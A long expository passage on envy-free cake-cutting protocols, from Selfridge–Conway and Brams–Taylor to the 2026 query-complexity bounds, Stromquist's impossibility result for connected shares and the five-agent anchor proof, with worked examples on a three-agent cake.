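After step 3 on the example cake, Ann values her own share at 20, Cara's at 10 and the residue at 10, which is just enough for her to dominate Cara. Ben dominates Ann because he values his own share at 20 and her share and the residue together at 20. He does not dominate Cara, because he values her share as highly as his own. Cara dominates nobody, because she values the residue alone at 20.

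This scheme does not extend easily to a fourth agent. With three agents, once Ann dominated Cara, she could envy only Ben, and picking before him prevented that. With four, one trim no longer creates enough ties, a second agent's trim can spoil a tie that the first agent made, and Ann dominates only the holders of pieces that lost enough cake. Dividing the trimmings is then another four-agent problem that leaves trimmings of its own, so the leftovers can shrink in every round without ever disappearing.

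### Four agents, with two who see equal quarters

Brams, Taylor and William Zwicker avoided this in their 1997 moving-knife procedure by making two agents indifferent at the start instead of one. The fourth agent here is Dan.

1. Ann and Ben use Austin's two-knife procedure to divide the cake into four pieces that both of them value at a quarter.
2. Cara trims her favourite piece, if necessary, until it ties with her second favourite.
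3. Dan picks first. Cara picks next and must take the trimmed piece if Dan has left it. Ann and Ben take the remaining two pieces.
4. Cara or Dan holds the trimmed piece. The other of them joins Ben, and the two use Austin's procedure to divide the trimmings into four parts that both value equally. The holder of the trimmed piece picks first and Ann second. Ben and his partner take what remains.

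The first three steps cause no envy, for the same reasons as before: Dan has first pick, Cara has two pieces tied for best, and Ann and Ben each get an untrimmed quarter. Ann and Ben now dominate the holder of the trimmed piece. In step 4, Ann therefore only has to avoid envying Ben and his partner, and she picks before both of them. Ben and his partner consider all four parts equal. One round of trimmings is enough, because Austin's procedure leaves no scraps.

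Making four equal pieces can take six cuts, so the procedure as described may need 6 + 1 + 6 = 13 cuts. Brams, Taylor and Zwicker give a maximum of eleven, which the following shortcut achieves. Before step 1, Ann and Ben each mark a quarter of the cake from the left end by their own values. The referee cuts at the leftmost mark. The person who made that mark values the piece at exactly a quarter of the cake, and the other values it at a quarter or less. They then divide the rest into three pieces that both value equally, which takes four more cuts.

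Suppose Ann's mark was leftmost. She values all four pieces equally, and Ben has three tied for best. If Ben picks before Ann in step 3, he can still take one of his best pieces, because at most one of the two untrimmed pieces then left can be the inferior one. Both agents still dominate the holder of the trimmed piece. The same shortcut works for the trimmings if the agent who values all four parts equally takes the last one. The total is then 5 + 1 + 5 = 11.

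On the example cake, Ann marks 1.5 and Ben marks 2.5, so the first cut is at 1.5. The rest is divided into three pieces that Ann values at 15 each and Ben at 17.5 each. One piece is connected, [3.75, 5.25], and the other two consist of two fragments each: [1.5, 2.5] with [5.5, 6], and [2.5, 3.75] with [5.25, 5.5]. Cara likes the connected piece best, at 26.25, and trims [3.75, 4.5] from it to reduce it to 15, her value for the piece that includes [5.5, 6].

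### A group that can afford to leave

For larger groups, Brams and Taylor published the first protocol with ordinary cuts in 1995. It always ends, but no function of the number of agents limits how long it takes. Gasarch notes that for every number N, some valuations make the protocol use at least N cuts. This happens because an agent may prefer her own share to another's by an arbitrarily small margin. To turn that margin into domination, the protocol must shrink the residue until she values it at less than the margin, which takes more rounds when the margin is smaller.

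Aziz and Mackenzie found the first envy-free protocol for four agents with a fixed limit on the number of queries (*A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents*, 2015). They extended the result to n agents the following year (*A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Any Number of Agents*, 2016). The n-agent protocol and its successors reduce the problem to smaller and smaller groups.

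Suppose nobody envies anybody so far, a residue R remains, and the agents can be split into two groups such that everyone in the first dominates everyone in the second. The first group can leave with the shares they hold, and the second group divides R by the same protocol. No one who leaves will envy anyone who stays, even if a single agent ends up with all of R. Those who stay will not envy those who left, because they did not envy them before and their own shares can only grow. They will not envy one another either, because both the earlier division and the division of R are envy-free. Two remaining agents divide the residue by cut-and-choose, and a single remaining agent takes all of it.

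The protocol therefore has to create enough domination for some group to leave, in a number of steps that does not depend on how small the margins are. Aziz and Mackenzie's solution was so complicated that few people understood it. Psomas (2026) reports in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* that other researchers found a five-agent counterexample to an early version of their trimming routine, which Aziz and Mackenzie revised in 2017. Psomas knows of no error in the revised protocol but writes that he does not understand it. His own version has a proof short enough to teach in about one lecture.

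### Core, reassignment and repair

Each round of Psomas's protocol starts with envy-free shares X and a residue R. In the first round, the shares are empty and R is the whole cake.

The first step is *Core*. One agent, the cutter, divides R into n pieces that she values equally. A trimming routine then gives each agent the end part of a different piece, so that no agent envies another and at least one piece stays whole. The cutter gets exactly 1/n of R by her own values, because her part comes from a single piece and she would envy the holder of the whole piece if she got less. On the example cake, Core with Ann as cutter gives the same result as the first three steps of Selfridge and Conway's protocol: [0, 2] for Ann, [2, 4] for Ben, [5, 6] for Cara, and a new residue [4, 5].

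Call the new residue U. The cutter's advantage over another agent is the amount by which she values her own new piece above theirs. Her advantages over all the other agents add up to exactly her value for U, because n times her value for her own piece is v(R), while all n pieces together are worth v(R) − v(U) to her. In the example, Ann's advantages are 0 over Ben and 10 over Cara, and she values U at 10. Since there are n − 1 other agents, the cutter always has an advantage of at least v(U)/(n − 1) over one of them.

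If she does not yet dominate that agent, more calls to Core can establish dominance. Each call with her as cutter leaves a residue worth at most (n − 1)/n of its previous value to her, and no call reduces her advantage, since each adds an envy-free division to the shares. She therefore soon values the residue at less than her advantage. But if she already dominates that agent, the new advantage is useless, and this could happen in every round.

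*Reassignment* deals with this by letting the agents exchange the pieces that Core has just handed out. Let P be the piece the cutter finds much worse than her own. Each agent judges how much worse P is than her own new piece, as a fraction of her value of U. The cutter's fraction is large, and the fraction for the holder of P is zero. Psomas marks out n − 1 consecutive ranges of fractions between these two extremes, each with a top 4n² times its bottom. Only n − 2 other agents remain, so at least one range contains no agent's fraction. This gap separates the agents who find P nearly as good as their own piece from those who find it far worse.

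Some agent i who finds P far worse must fail to dominate some agent j who finds it nearly as good. Otherwise, all the agents who find P far worse would dominate all those who find it nearly as good, and could leave at once. The protocol gives P to j. The previous holder of P takes another agent's piece, that agent takes the next one's, and so on until somebody takes the piece that j gave up. Each agent in this chain takes a piece from someone she does not dominate. If she would lose more than a tiny amount by doing so, she would already have a useful advantage over that person, and the protocol would use that advantage without any exchange. After the exchange, i has a clear advantage over j, and nobody has lost more than a tiny fraction α of their value of U.

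The exchange may have created a little envy, which *Repair* removes without cutting into any share. Each agent marks the residue into many parts that she values equally, and all the agents' marks together divide it into cells that are each worth little to every agent. With three agents and the smallest α that the protocol may need, each agent makes 186,623 marks. The agents then take turns choosing their favourite cells, n − 1 each. The referee puts each agent's chosen cells in front of the share she already holds and runs the trimming routine again, so that the trims come out of those cells.

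These buffers are deep enough to protect the old shares. Each share's level is the number of its cells that survive the trimming intact, or −1 if a trim reached the old share. At least one share stays whole, at the top level. Since there are n + 1 possible levels and only n shares, if another share were at −1, some level in between would be empty. Because the agents took turns choosing cells, every agent whose original share lay above the empty level would strictly prefer that share to all those below it. These agents would therefore hold all the shares above the empty level. But the routine trims a group of pieces only if some agent outside the group values one of the trimmed pieces exactly as much as her own. No agent above the empty level would value a share below it as much as her own, so a trim cannot have reached an old share.

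The cells are too small to cancel i's advantage over j's former share. Agent i acts as cutter in repeated calls to Core until the residue is worth less to her than that advantage. This takes at most n(n + 1)·ln(4n²) calls, rounded up, or 44 for three agents. She then dominates whoever holds that share.

Shares can change hands during Repair, but an agent who dominated a share's holder before the round dominates its new holder afterwards. The number of pairs in which one agent dominates another therefore rises in every round. There are fewer than n² such pairs, so some group can leave within n² rounds, however close the agents' preferences are.

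### Replacing a search with medians

The trimming routine takes the most steps in Psomas's protocol because it tries every order of the agents with every order of the pieces. Each agent in turn starts with a whole piece, and the referee trims it just enough that no earlier agent envies it. If any envy remains at the end, the referee tries the next pair of orders.

On the example cake, the order Ann, Ben, Cara succeeds with the left, middle and right pieces. Ben would envy Cara's [4, 6], so the referee trims it to [5, 6]. Suppose Cara instead comes second with the middle piece, and Ben third with the right one. Cara values her piece at 10, so the referee must trim Ben's to [5½, 6]. Ben values his trimmed piece at 10 and Cara's at 20, so the attempt fails. Psomas proves that at least one pair of orders always succeeds, but there are (n!)² such pairs, which is 36 for three agents and about 13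 trillion for ten. His bound on the whole protocol is 2·32ⁿ·n⁷·(n!)² queries, or about five billion for three agents.

In November 2026 Aziz found a way to trim with a number of queries that grows only as a power of n. Aziz shows that if every agent gives some value to every stretch of cake, all trims of the required kind keep the same end parts, although agents may sometimes be able to swap them. The referee therefore has to find one number for each agent, the value of her final piece. On the example cake all three numbers are 20.

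These numbers would be easy to find if the referee knew which agent would get which piece. The referee would keep an upper limit on each agent's final value, starting with no limit. In each round, the referee would trim every piece until no agent valued it above her own limit, then lower the limit of the agent assigned to that piece to her value for what was left of the piece.

With the correct assignment, the first round sets the limits for Ann, Ben and Cara at 20, 20 and 40. In the second round, Ben's limit cuts the right piece back to [5, 6] and Cara's limit falls to 20, after which nothing changes. If Cara is instead assigned to the middle piece and Ben to the right one, the first round gives limits of 20, 30 and 10. Cara's limit then cuts the right piece back to [5½, 6], and Ben's limit drops to 10, below his true number.

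Aziz proves that this pattern holds in general. Under a correct assignment, the limits never fall below the true numbers, and under any assignment, every limit is at or below the true number within n rounds. A referee could run all n! assignments and take the highest limit found for each agent, but different assignments lead to different questions, so the referee would have to ask far too many.

His solution is to use the same questions for many assignments. The referee sorts the limits from all the candidate assignments by size, asks about only a few of them, evenly spaced in that order, and rounds every other limit up to the next one asked about. Rounding up cannot push a correct assignment below the true numbers, but it can keep some wrong assignments too high, so the highest limit is no longer reliable. The median is still reliable because, after 4n rounds, at least five eighths of the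 candidates have all their limits at or below the true numbers, so the median for each agent is at or below her true number.

The referee then tests whether pieces can be matched to agents at the median values. The test either confirms that these are the true numbers or identifies an agent whose median is too low. In that case, every candidate whose limit for this agent is at or below the median must be wrong. The referee discards these candidates, which make up at least half of the total, and starts again with the rest. Ten agents have 3,628,800 possible assignments, so 22 such phases are always enough.

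One trim takes O(n⁵ log n) queries this way. Aziz also redesigned Repair so that a single call shrinks the residue enough to turn the advantage into domination, without repeated calls to Core. The full protocol takes O(n⁷ log n) queries, or O(n⁶ log n) in a variant that trims less often. These changes reduce the number of queries but not the computation, because in the direct version the referee still has to track all n! assignments privately.

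### From a tower of powers to n³

Aziz and Mackenzie's 2016 limit was a tower of six n's, n^n^n^n^n^n. Much of its size came from exchanges of pieces. One exchange may need to give Ann the same piece that another needs to give Ben, so the protocol stored an enormous number of partial divisions and made each exchange in a different one. In 2023 Sokolov lowered the limit to about n^(8n²), which is still roughly 10⁷⁷ for four agents.

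Ye and Bai (2026), in *Cutting Down the Tower*, showed that a polynomial number of stored divisions is enough. If only a few stored divisions can serve a particular pair of agents, the protocol excludes those divisions at the start and handles that pair another way. The remaining pairs then have enough suitable divisions for each pair to get its own. This left the trimming routine as the only exponential part of the protocol.

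Mackenzie and Suzuki avoided that problem in October 2026 by using randomness. Their protocol compensates envious agents with extra cake instead of searching for the right trims. Suppose Ann values two bundles at 10% and 14% of her value for the whole residue, and Ben values them at 10% and 16% of his. The total is highest if Ann takes the first and Ben the second, but Ann then envies Ben. Giving Ann a piece of the residue that both value at 5% raises her bundle to 15% for both of them, so she no longer envies Ben, and he still prefers his own bundle at 16%. Any piece that both value at between 4% and 6% would work.

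Agents rarely agree on the value of a piece of residue, so the protocol compensates each agent with a piece worth exactly the required amount to that agent and limits how much the others disagree about its value. It finds suitable pieces by sampling random points of the cake. It checks every promised inequality exactly before accepting a division, so unlucky samples make the protocol take longer but never cause envy.

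The table lists limits on the number of queries for an exactly envy-free division of the whole cake. Õ is like O but ignores logarithmic factors, and o(1) is a term that approaches zero as n grows. "Expected" means the average number of queries over a protocol's random choices, for the agents' valuations that make that average highest.

| Date | Protocol | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Brams–Taylor | finite, but no limit in terms of n |
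| 2016 | Aziz and Mackenzie | a tower of six n's |
| 2023 | Sokolov | n^(8n²(1 + o(1))) |
| September 2026 | Ye and Bai | n^O(1)·2ⁿ |
| October 2026 | Psomas | 2^O(n log n) |
| October 2026 | Mackenzie and Suzuki | Õ(n³⁰) expected |
| November 2026 | *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* | O(n¹² log n) expected |
| November 2026 | Aziz | O(n⁶ log n) |
| December 2026 | Ye and ten others | Θ(n³), the best possible for deterministic protocols |

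Aziz also reports a research note of 12 November in which Mackenzie and Suzuki reduced their expected number to Õ(n⁵).

The result in the last row settles the question for deterministic protocols. *Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (2026; second version 2 December), by Ye and ten other researchers, gives a protocol that uses O(n³) queries and proves that every deterministic protocol needs Ω(n³) in the worst case.

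Psomas used the AI models Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT-6 Astra to generate the first version of every proof in his paper, then checked each one line by line and rewrote most of them. According to Gasarch, the Θ(n³) paper used GPT-6.2 Astra and deliberately has no human authors, only contributors.

The O(n³) protocol permanently settles each of the n² comparisons between an agent and a bundle, using O(n) queries per comparison on average. It chooses an assignment of bundles with the highest total value and uses the prices that support it, like the payment between 4 and 6 in the example above. Where these prices leave slack, the protocol uses payments in cake to turn that slack into permanent domination.

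The proof keeps track of progress with the sum of the cubes of the group sizes. This quantity starts at n³, when all the agents form one group. If a group of m splits into groups of a and b, the sum falls by

m³ − a³ − b³ = 3abm.

That is 3m for each of the ab pairs of agents the split separates, which is within a limit proportional to the group's size for each comparison the protocol settles.

An older and weaker lower bound is due to Ariel Procaccia, who proved in 2009 that envy-freeness needs Ω(n²) queries. This was the first proof that it needs more queries than proportionality, for which O(n log n) are enough. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* extends the bound to randomised protocols with an argument that shows where the n² comes from.

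If all the agents value the cake evenly, an envy-free division must give each of them exactly 1/n of its length. Suppose one agent's values then rise in a very narrow strip and fall slightly across a surrounding stretch just over 1/n of the cake long, so that the stretch's total value is unchanged. A query can reveal this only if the referee puts it to that agent and one of its two endpoints falls inside the stretch. The chance of both is about 2/n². If no query reveals the change, the referee makes the same division as before, and the altered agent envies whoever holds the strip, unless she holds it herself. Altering two agents at once rules out that exception. A protocol that always succeeds therefore needs at least n(n − 1)/2 queries on average when all the agents value the cake evenly. For ten agents this is 45, more than the 34 marks of Even–Paz halving.

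In the Ω(n³) proof, the hidden information is harder to find. The proof divides the agents into groups and assigns each group a secret digit, encoded by moving tiny amounts of value from one place on the cake to another. A protocol needs Ω(n²) queries to find each group's digit, and without the digit it cannot guarantee an envy-free division. Since the number of groups is proportional to n, the total is Ω(n³). The bound holds even if every agent's values are smooth and almost uniform across the cake.

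Gasarch writes that any protocol must use Ω(n³) queries, but the paper proves this only for deterministic protocols. Randomised protocols need somewhere between n² and n³ queries.

### Shares in many fragments

All these protocols give up connected shares to guarantee envy-freeness. The referee divides the trimmings and adds them to shares from other parts of the cake, and each further round can add more fragments. Ann already has two fragments after Selfridge and Conway's protocol, in which at most one agent trims once. In general, there can be as many cuts as Cut queries. A limit of the order of n³ therefore allows about a thousand cuts for ten agents, whereas connected shares would need nine. This may not matter for broadcast time or an actual cake, but few heirs would want their share of a farm to be a hundred separate strips.

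Agents can stop earlier if they don't need to divide the whole cake. Aziz and Mackenzie showed that after at most n³(n²)ⁿ queries, their 2016 protocol has given every agent a proportional share of the whole cake without envy, although some cake remains unallocated.

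## Replacing continuous motion with a finite number of questions

The last-diminisher protocol can replace a single moving knife with marks because each agent can use her own values to say in advance where she would call for a cut. Brânzei and Nisan write that Dubins and Spanier's procedure is the only moving-knife procedure that ordinary queries can reproduce exactly.

In Austin's two-knife procedure, nobody can name the stopping point in advance. For any position of the left knife, Ann can mark where the right knife must go for her to value the piece between them at half the cake, and Ben can say how much he values that piece. But the position at which both value it at half depends on both their measures, and each agent knows only their own. While the knives move, Ben only has to recognise that position when they reach it, whereas a referee who asks questions has to find it.

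### Cakes with only one right pair of cuts

At a seminar in 2007, Steven Brams asked whether a finite protocol could always give three agents connected shares without envy. Stromquist (2008), in *Envy-free cake divisions cannot be found by finite protocols*, proved that none can for three or more agents. In his model, the referee names an agent and a value at each step, and the agent marks the point where the cake to its left reaches that value. All the agents then reveal their values up to the new mark. The referee may stop at any time and cut at existing marks. A protocol is finite if it always stops eventually, so the theorem also excludes protocols that, like Brams and Taylor's of 1995, have no limit on the number of steps that holds for every cake.

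The proof uses a *rigid measure system*, Stromquist's term for a set of values under which only one pair of cuts is envy-free. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara had the following values instead of their usual ones, for some points x and y.

| | [0, x] | [x, y] | [y, 6] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| Ben | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Cara | 21 | 18 | 21 |

Suppose also that each agent's value per unit of length always stays strictly between 1/√2 and √2 times the average (about 0.71 and 1.41 times). Cuts at x and y allow two envy-free assignments. Ann can take the left piece, Ben the middle and Cara the right, or Cara can take the left, Ann the middle and Ben the right. Everyone gets 21 either way.

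No other cuts work. If the middle piece grows at one end or both, Ann and Ben both insist on it. If it shrinks, nobody accepts it. The remaining possibility is that both cuts move in the same direction, say to the right (one of them may stay put). The left piece then gains a sliver S₁ at x, and the right piece loses a sliver S₂ at y. Ann and Cara now prefer the left piece to the right one, so Ben has to take the right one. He accepts it only if

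21 − v(S₂) ≥ 21 − v(S₁) + v(S₂),

where v is his measure, so S₁ must be worth at least twice as much to him as S₂. Because values per unit of length vary by less than a factor of two, S₁ must then be longer than S₂, and no other agent can value S₂ at twice S₁ or more. It follows that Ann and Cara both prefer the left piece to the middle one as well, so nobody takes the middle one. Moving both cuts to the left fails for similar reasons.

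The referee therefore has to get marks at exactly x and y, and an adversary can always prevent this. Suppose the referee next asks Ann for the point where her value reaches 21, which is x. The adversary leaves Ann's measure alone and raises the repeated value in the table from 21 to, say, 21.01. The right cuts are now where Ann's measure reaches 21.01 and 42.02. The adversary adjusts Ben's and Cara's measures to match, but only in small neighbourhoods of x and y that contain no earlier marks. All the earlier answers remain correct, and Ann's new mark misses both cuts. By shrinking the neighbourhoods towards nothing, the adversary makes the measures converge to a rigid system on which the protocol never marks either cut.

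Stromquist compares the referee's task to guessing an arbitrary real number when told only whether each guess is too high or too low. Trying every rational value doesn't help, because the solution may be irrational. Choosing questions at random doesn't help either, since a random protocol can guarantee a result only if every possible sequence of its choices leads to that result.

The obstacle comes from requiring both connected shares and no envy at all among three or more agents. Cut-and-choose is enough for two agents, and the protocols in the previous section eliminate envy completely by allowing fragmented shares. The rest of this section covers connected shares that are only approximately envy-free.

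### A search in place of a movement

The referee can replace Austin's procedure with a search that halves the range at each step, which gets close to the right position quickly but may never reach it exactly. On the example cake with its usual values, Ann keeps her knives 3 apart, and Ben values the piece between them at 20 when the left knife is at 0 and at 40 when it is at 3. The referee asks Ann to mark the point that divides the range from 0 to 3 into two pieces she values equally, and then to mark where the right knife belongs. Ben evaluates the piece between the marks. If he values it at less than 30, the referee continues with the right half of the range, and otherwise with the left half.

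| Step | Left knife | Right knife | Ben's value of the piece between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 4.875 | 29.375 |
| 4 | 2.0625 | 5.0625 | 30.625 |
| 5 | 1.96875 | 4.96875 | 29.84375 |

The moving knives would stop at 2 and 5. The search never reaches these positions exactly, because it only tries positions that are 3 times a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and reaching 2 would require the fraction two thirds. But Ben's value for the piece changes by at most 10 per unit of movement here, so after 12 steps it is within 0.01 of 30. Ten more steps make the error bound about a thousand times smaller. In general, if the whole cake is worth 1 to each agent, reducing the error to ε takes O(log 1/ε) queries.

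Brânzei and Nisan proved that no choice of questions does substantially better. Their adversary keeps each of the two cuts hidden in a short interval, and it can answer every query so that these intervals shrink only to a hundredth of their length. The referee therefore needs Ω(log 1/ε) queries to halve a cake between two agents with two cuts.

The same kind of search can replace Barbanel and Brams's two-knife procedure for three agents. On the example cake, Ann's knives are at x and 2x, and the search covers x from 2 to 3. With cuts at 2.5 and 5, Ben and Cara both want the middle piece, so the referee tries a smaller x. With cuts at 2.25 and 4.5, both want the right piece. With cuts at 2.375 and 4.75, Ben prefers the middle piece, 23.75 to 22.5, and Cara prefers the right one, 25 to 23.125. Ann values the left and middle pieces equally, at 23.75, so she is content with the left one.

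This division is exactly envy-free and took only three steps. Ben's preference switches when x is 2⅓ and Cara's when x is 2.4, and any x between the two works. Stromquist's theorem shows only that for some valuations this range shrinks to a single point, which a search can miss. In those cases the referee can stop when the remaining envy is at most ε, a standard known as *ε-envy-freeness*.

Using questions instead of knives also removes a danger to honest agents. Stromquist's 1980 procedure needed a rule against jumping knives, but agents in the search can only give answers, so the general argument about lies applies. If the protocol gives every group of honest agents an ε-envy-free division, Ann can limit her own envy to ε by answering honestly, whatever the others say.

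### What counts as a moving-knife step

To show that such searches work in general, Brânzei and Nisan define a *moving-knife step*, which has a clock and a fixed number of devices, each controlled by one agent. Each device is either a knife, which has a position on the cake, or a *trigger*, which has a numerical value. The first device is a knife whose position equals the time. Each later device depends on the time and the devices before it, and its owner can determine its current value by answering a fixed number of queries. When every agent gives positive value to every stretch of cake, this dependence must be *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that a small change in the inputs changes the result by at most a constant times as much.

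A moving-knife step ends at a moment when a trigger equals zero. Only a trigger whose sign differs between the start and end of the run can end the step, and the intermediate value theorem guarantees that such a trigger reaches zero at some moment. If there are several such moments, the protocol must work with any of them. A full protocol consists of a limited number of moving-knife steps and ordinary queries.

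Once Ann has marked her half, Austin's procedure needs only two knives and one trigger. The left knife's position is set by the clock, the right knife moves so that the piece between them stays worth half to Ann, and the trigger is Ben's value of that piece minus half. Stromquist's 1980 procedure needs four knives and four triggers.

The definition also covers a new procedure for connected equitable shares among any number of agents who value every stretch of cake. The first agent slides a knife from the left end. The second keeps a knife at the point where the next piece is worth as much to her as the first piece is to the first agent, and each later agent does the same for the piece after that. The last agent calls when her knife reaches the right end. On the example cake, in the order Ann, Ben, Cara, the cuts fall at 2.4 and 4.8, and each agent gets 24. Running the procedure for every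 order of the agents always produces at least one division that is also proportional. Like any equitable procedure, it relies on everyone being honest.

Brânzei and Nisan then prove that O(log 1/ε) queries can simulate any protocol of this kind to within an error of ε, with no more cuts than the original, if the number of agents, devices and steps is fixed. The referee repeatedly asks the first agent to halve the remaining range, works out the state of every device at that point, and keeps the half in which the trigger changes sign.

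The theorem requires each agent's value per unit of length to lie between two positive constants. The lower limit matters because the referee has no clock and halves the range by one agent's values. If she places almost no value on a long stretch, the range can still be wide when it is nearly worthless to her, and the other agents' values may change a great deal across it. The upper limit prevents a short range from containing much value. If the referee may also ask about points that nobody has marked, he can halve the range by length, and the lower limit becomes unnecessary.

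The procedures of Austin and of Barbanel and Brams need neither limit, because the referee can search twice. He first narrows the range until it is worth less than ε to Ann. Any position in it is then good enough for her, so he continues by halving the range according to Ben's values.

The other condition is *robustness*. If the referee replaces every exact outcome in the protocol with one that is slightly off, the final division must still be approximately fair. Brânzei and Nisan show why this is necessary by changing the last rule of Austin's procedure. Under their rule, if both agents value the piece between the knives at exactly half, Ben takes it and Ann takes the rest. Otherwise, Ann takes the entire cake. With perfect knives and honest agents, the second case never arises, so the procedure always produces an exact division. In the search shown in the table, Ben's value gets as close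 to 30 as the referee likes but never equals it, so Ben gets nothing, however small the error when the search stops.

The modified rule is contrived, and the published procedures don't behave this way. The theorem covers Austin's procedure, its extension to more pieces, and the procedures of Stromquist, Webb, and Barbanel and Brams. It also covers the four-agent procedure of Brams, Taylor and Zwicker and the five-agent procedure of Saberi and Wang.

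### The price of a small amount of envy

A crude method finds a connected, nearly envy-free division for any number of agents. Each agent marks the cake into many small pieces that she values equally. A connected envy-free division exists, and moving its cuts to nearby marks barely changes anyone's values, so the referee can try all combinations of marks, without further queries, until he finds a division with little envy. This takes O(n/ε) queries, where n is the number of agents and ε is the permitted envy, so halving ε doubles the number of queries. With a bound logarithmic in 1/ε, halving ε adds only a constant number.

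In November 2026, Mackenzie and Suzuki determined, for every number of agents except six, which of these two patterns applies. The table gives the number of queries needed for a connected ε-envy-free division with additive values and a fixed number of agents.

| Agents | Queries that are enough | Queries that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, with no envy at all | |
| 3 | O(log 1/ε) | Ω(log 1/ε) |
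| 4 | O(log 1/ε) | Ω(log 1/ε) |
| 5 | O(log² 1/ε) | Ω(log 1/ε) |
| 6 | O(1/ε) | Ω(log 1/ε) |
| 7 or more | O(1/ε) | Ω(ε^(−1/3)) |

Making ε a million times smaller adds a constant number of queries for three or four agents, but multiplies the number needed for seven by a hundred. Mackenzie and Suzuki say they directed the AI systems OpenAI Codex and Anthropic Claude, which developed the proofs. The proof checker Lean has verified the new entries in the table.

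Brânzei and Nisan derive the logarithmic minimum from a version of Stromquist's rigid systems in which a short interval replaces each of the two critical points. As long as no mark falls inside these intervals, every available division leaves someone with envy of at least a hundredth of an interval's value. Each question can shorten the intervals by a factor of at most a hundred, so the referee needs on the order of log 1/ε questions.

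*Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Four Agents*, by Hollender and Rubinstein, gives a protocol that uses O(log² 1/ε) queries. Mackenzie and Suzuki remove one logarithm by arranging the search so that no one competes for the two middle pieces. For any positions of the two outer cuts, each agent has two marks. The first is the leftmost position of the middle cut at which she finds the left-middle piece as good as the better end piece. The second is the rightmost position at which she finds the right-middle piece as good as the better end piece. The referee moves the outer cuts until the second-leftmost of the first marks coincides with the second-rightmost of the second marks, and places the middle cut there. Two agents can then take the middle pieces as their favourites, and each of the other two has an end piece among her favourites. Envy can remain only if the other two both want the same end piece.

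As the outer cuts move right together under this rule, each agent's preference between the ends switches once, from the right end to the left. The referee finds the four switches with four searches, and at most four more searches lead to an envy-free division. Each search looks for the point where a single quantity, determined by a fixed number of marks, equals zero. No search runs inside another, so their question counts add instead of multiplying.

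These searches also suggest a moving-knife procedure. Carrying them out exactly with moving knives would seem to produce a connected envy-free division for four agents who value every stretch of cake. That would answer Barbanel and Brams's question of whether three cuts can be enough. This is a reading of the proof, and checking it would include determining what each agent can secure if the others move their knives dishonestly.

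The proof of the lower bound for seven agents encodes a hidden path in the cake. The path visits one point in each of N layers, and each layer has N points. Probing a point on the path reveals the previous and next points, while probing any other point reveals only that it is not on the path. Finding the end of the path takes at least N − 1 probes in the worst case, because an adversary can keep the next point hidden until someone follows the path to it.

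Mackenzie and Suzuki turn the path into two curves in a square. One joins the bottom left corner to the top right, and the other the top left to the bottom right, so they must cross. The curves follow the path so that they cross only once, at a place that identifies the path's last point.

Seven agents' values then encode the curves. The cake has seven slots, and each agent strongly prefers two of them. These preferences form a single cycle, so in any nearly envy-free division either every agent gets the first of her two slots or every agent gets the second. The exact position of one of the six cuts specifies a point on the first curve, and the position of another specifies a point on the second. A division can be nearly envy-free only if these two points nearly coincide, so every such division reveals where the curves cross and where the path ends.

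The answer to a question about the cake is an exact real number, which could in principle encode the entire path. The construction prevents this by making every answer depend on a constant number of the path's points, so the referee needs a number of queries proportional to N. Drawing the curves takes on the order of N³ steps, and the division reveals their crossing only if the permitted envy is at most on the order of 1/N³. Choosing N to match a given ε gives the bound of ε^(−1/3). The bound also holds for the expected number of queries of randomised protocols that succeed at least two thirds of the time on every cake.

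### Five agents and an anchor

In *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* (2026), Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues used only the intermediate value theorem to prove that connected envy-free divisions exist for five agents, whereas Stromquist's general proof needs a fixed-point theorem. They obtained the algorithm behind their proof from the AI model ChatGPT 6 Astra at the end of October 2026, independently of Mackenzie and Suzuki, and then spent several weeks simplifying it.

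The idea is easiest to see with three agents. Suppose one cut, the *anchor*, has been made somewhere on the cake. Each agent marks the point that she thinks halves the value of the part to the left of the anchor, and the referee makes a second cut at the middle mark. At least two agents then find the piece to the left of the second cut at least as good as the piece between the cuts, and at least two find the piece between the cuts at least as good as the left one. Whichever agent leaves, the other two can therefore take one of these pieces each without envying each other. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call this property *robustness*, though it is unrelated to the effect of small errors.

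The anchor now slides from the right end towards the left. The piece to its right starts out empty and grows until it is the entire cake, so at some point an agent becomes the first to find it as good as the better of the other two pieces, and takes it. Each remaining agent still likes one of the other pieces at least as much, and robustness lets them share those pieces without envy. On the example cake, Ben is first, when the anchor is at 5 and the second cut is at 3. He takes [5, 6], Ann takes [0, 3] and Cara takes [3, 5]. With three agents, this amounts to Stromquist's 1980 procedure run from the other end.

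With more agents, it is hard to keep the pieces robust at every position of the anchor. Suppose the cake is divided for four agents into two pieces to the left of the anchor, one just to its right, and the remainder at the far right. When the anchor is near the right end, the piece just to its right is tiny, and nobody will accept it in place of one of the large pieces on the left. Those large pieces would have to shrink, leaving some cake on the left unused.

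The five-agent proof therefore uses four main pieces and allows unused cake on both sides of the anchor. On the left, P₁ starts at the left end of the cake, P₂ ends at the anchor, and a spare piece L lies between them. On the right, P₃ starts at the anchor, P₄ ends at the right end of the cake, and a spare piece R lies between them.

| Left end | | | Anchor | | | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
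| P₁ | L | P₂ | \| | P₃ | R | P₄ |

The main pieces must be robust, meaning that whichever of the five agents leaves, the other four can share them without envy. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that once the length of P₁ is fixed, exactly one choice of the other three lengths makes them robust. The other three pieces are very small when P₁ is, and they grow with it until the main pieces completely fill one side of the anchor and either L or R disappears. This determines all the pieces for every position of the anchor, and they change continuously as the anchor moves.

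The anchor again slides left from the right end. At the start, R is empty and L is the entire cake. When the anchor reaches the left end, R is the entire cake. Somewhere in between, an agent becomes the first to find R as good as any other piece. Every stretch of cake has value to her, so an empty piece can't be among her favourites. Since R isn't empty, L must be, which leaves exactly five pieces. She takes R, and the other four share the main pieces without envying one another. They don't envy her either, because each still likes some main piece at least as much as R.

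Turning the proof into a search gives a protocol with O(log³ 1/ε) queries in which agents only value intervals, and their values need not be additive. A direct approach would need five nested searches. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues reduce this by going through the limited number of patterns in which agents can be indifferent between pieces. The O(log² 1/ε) bound in the table applies to additive values and also uses queries in which agents mark the cake.

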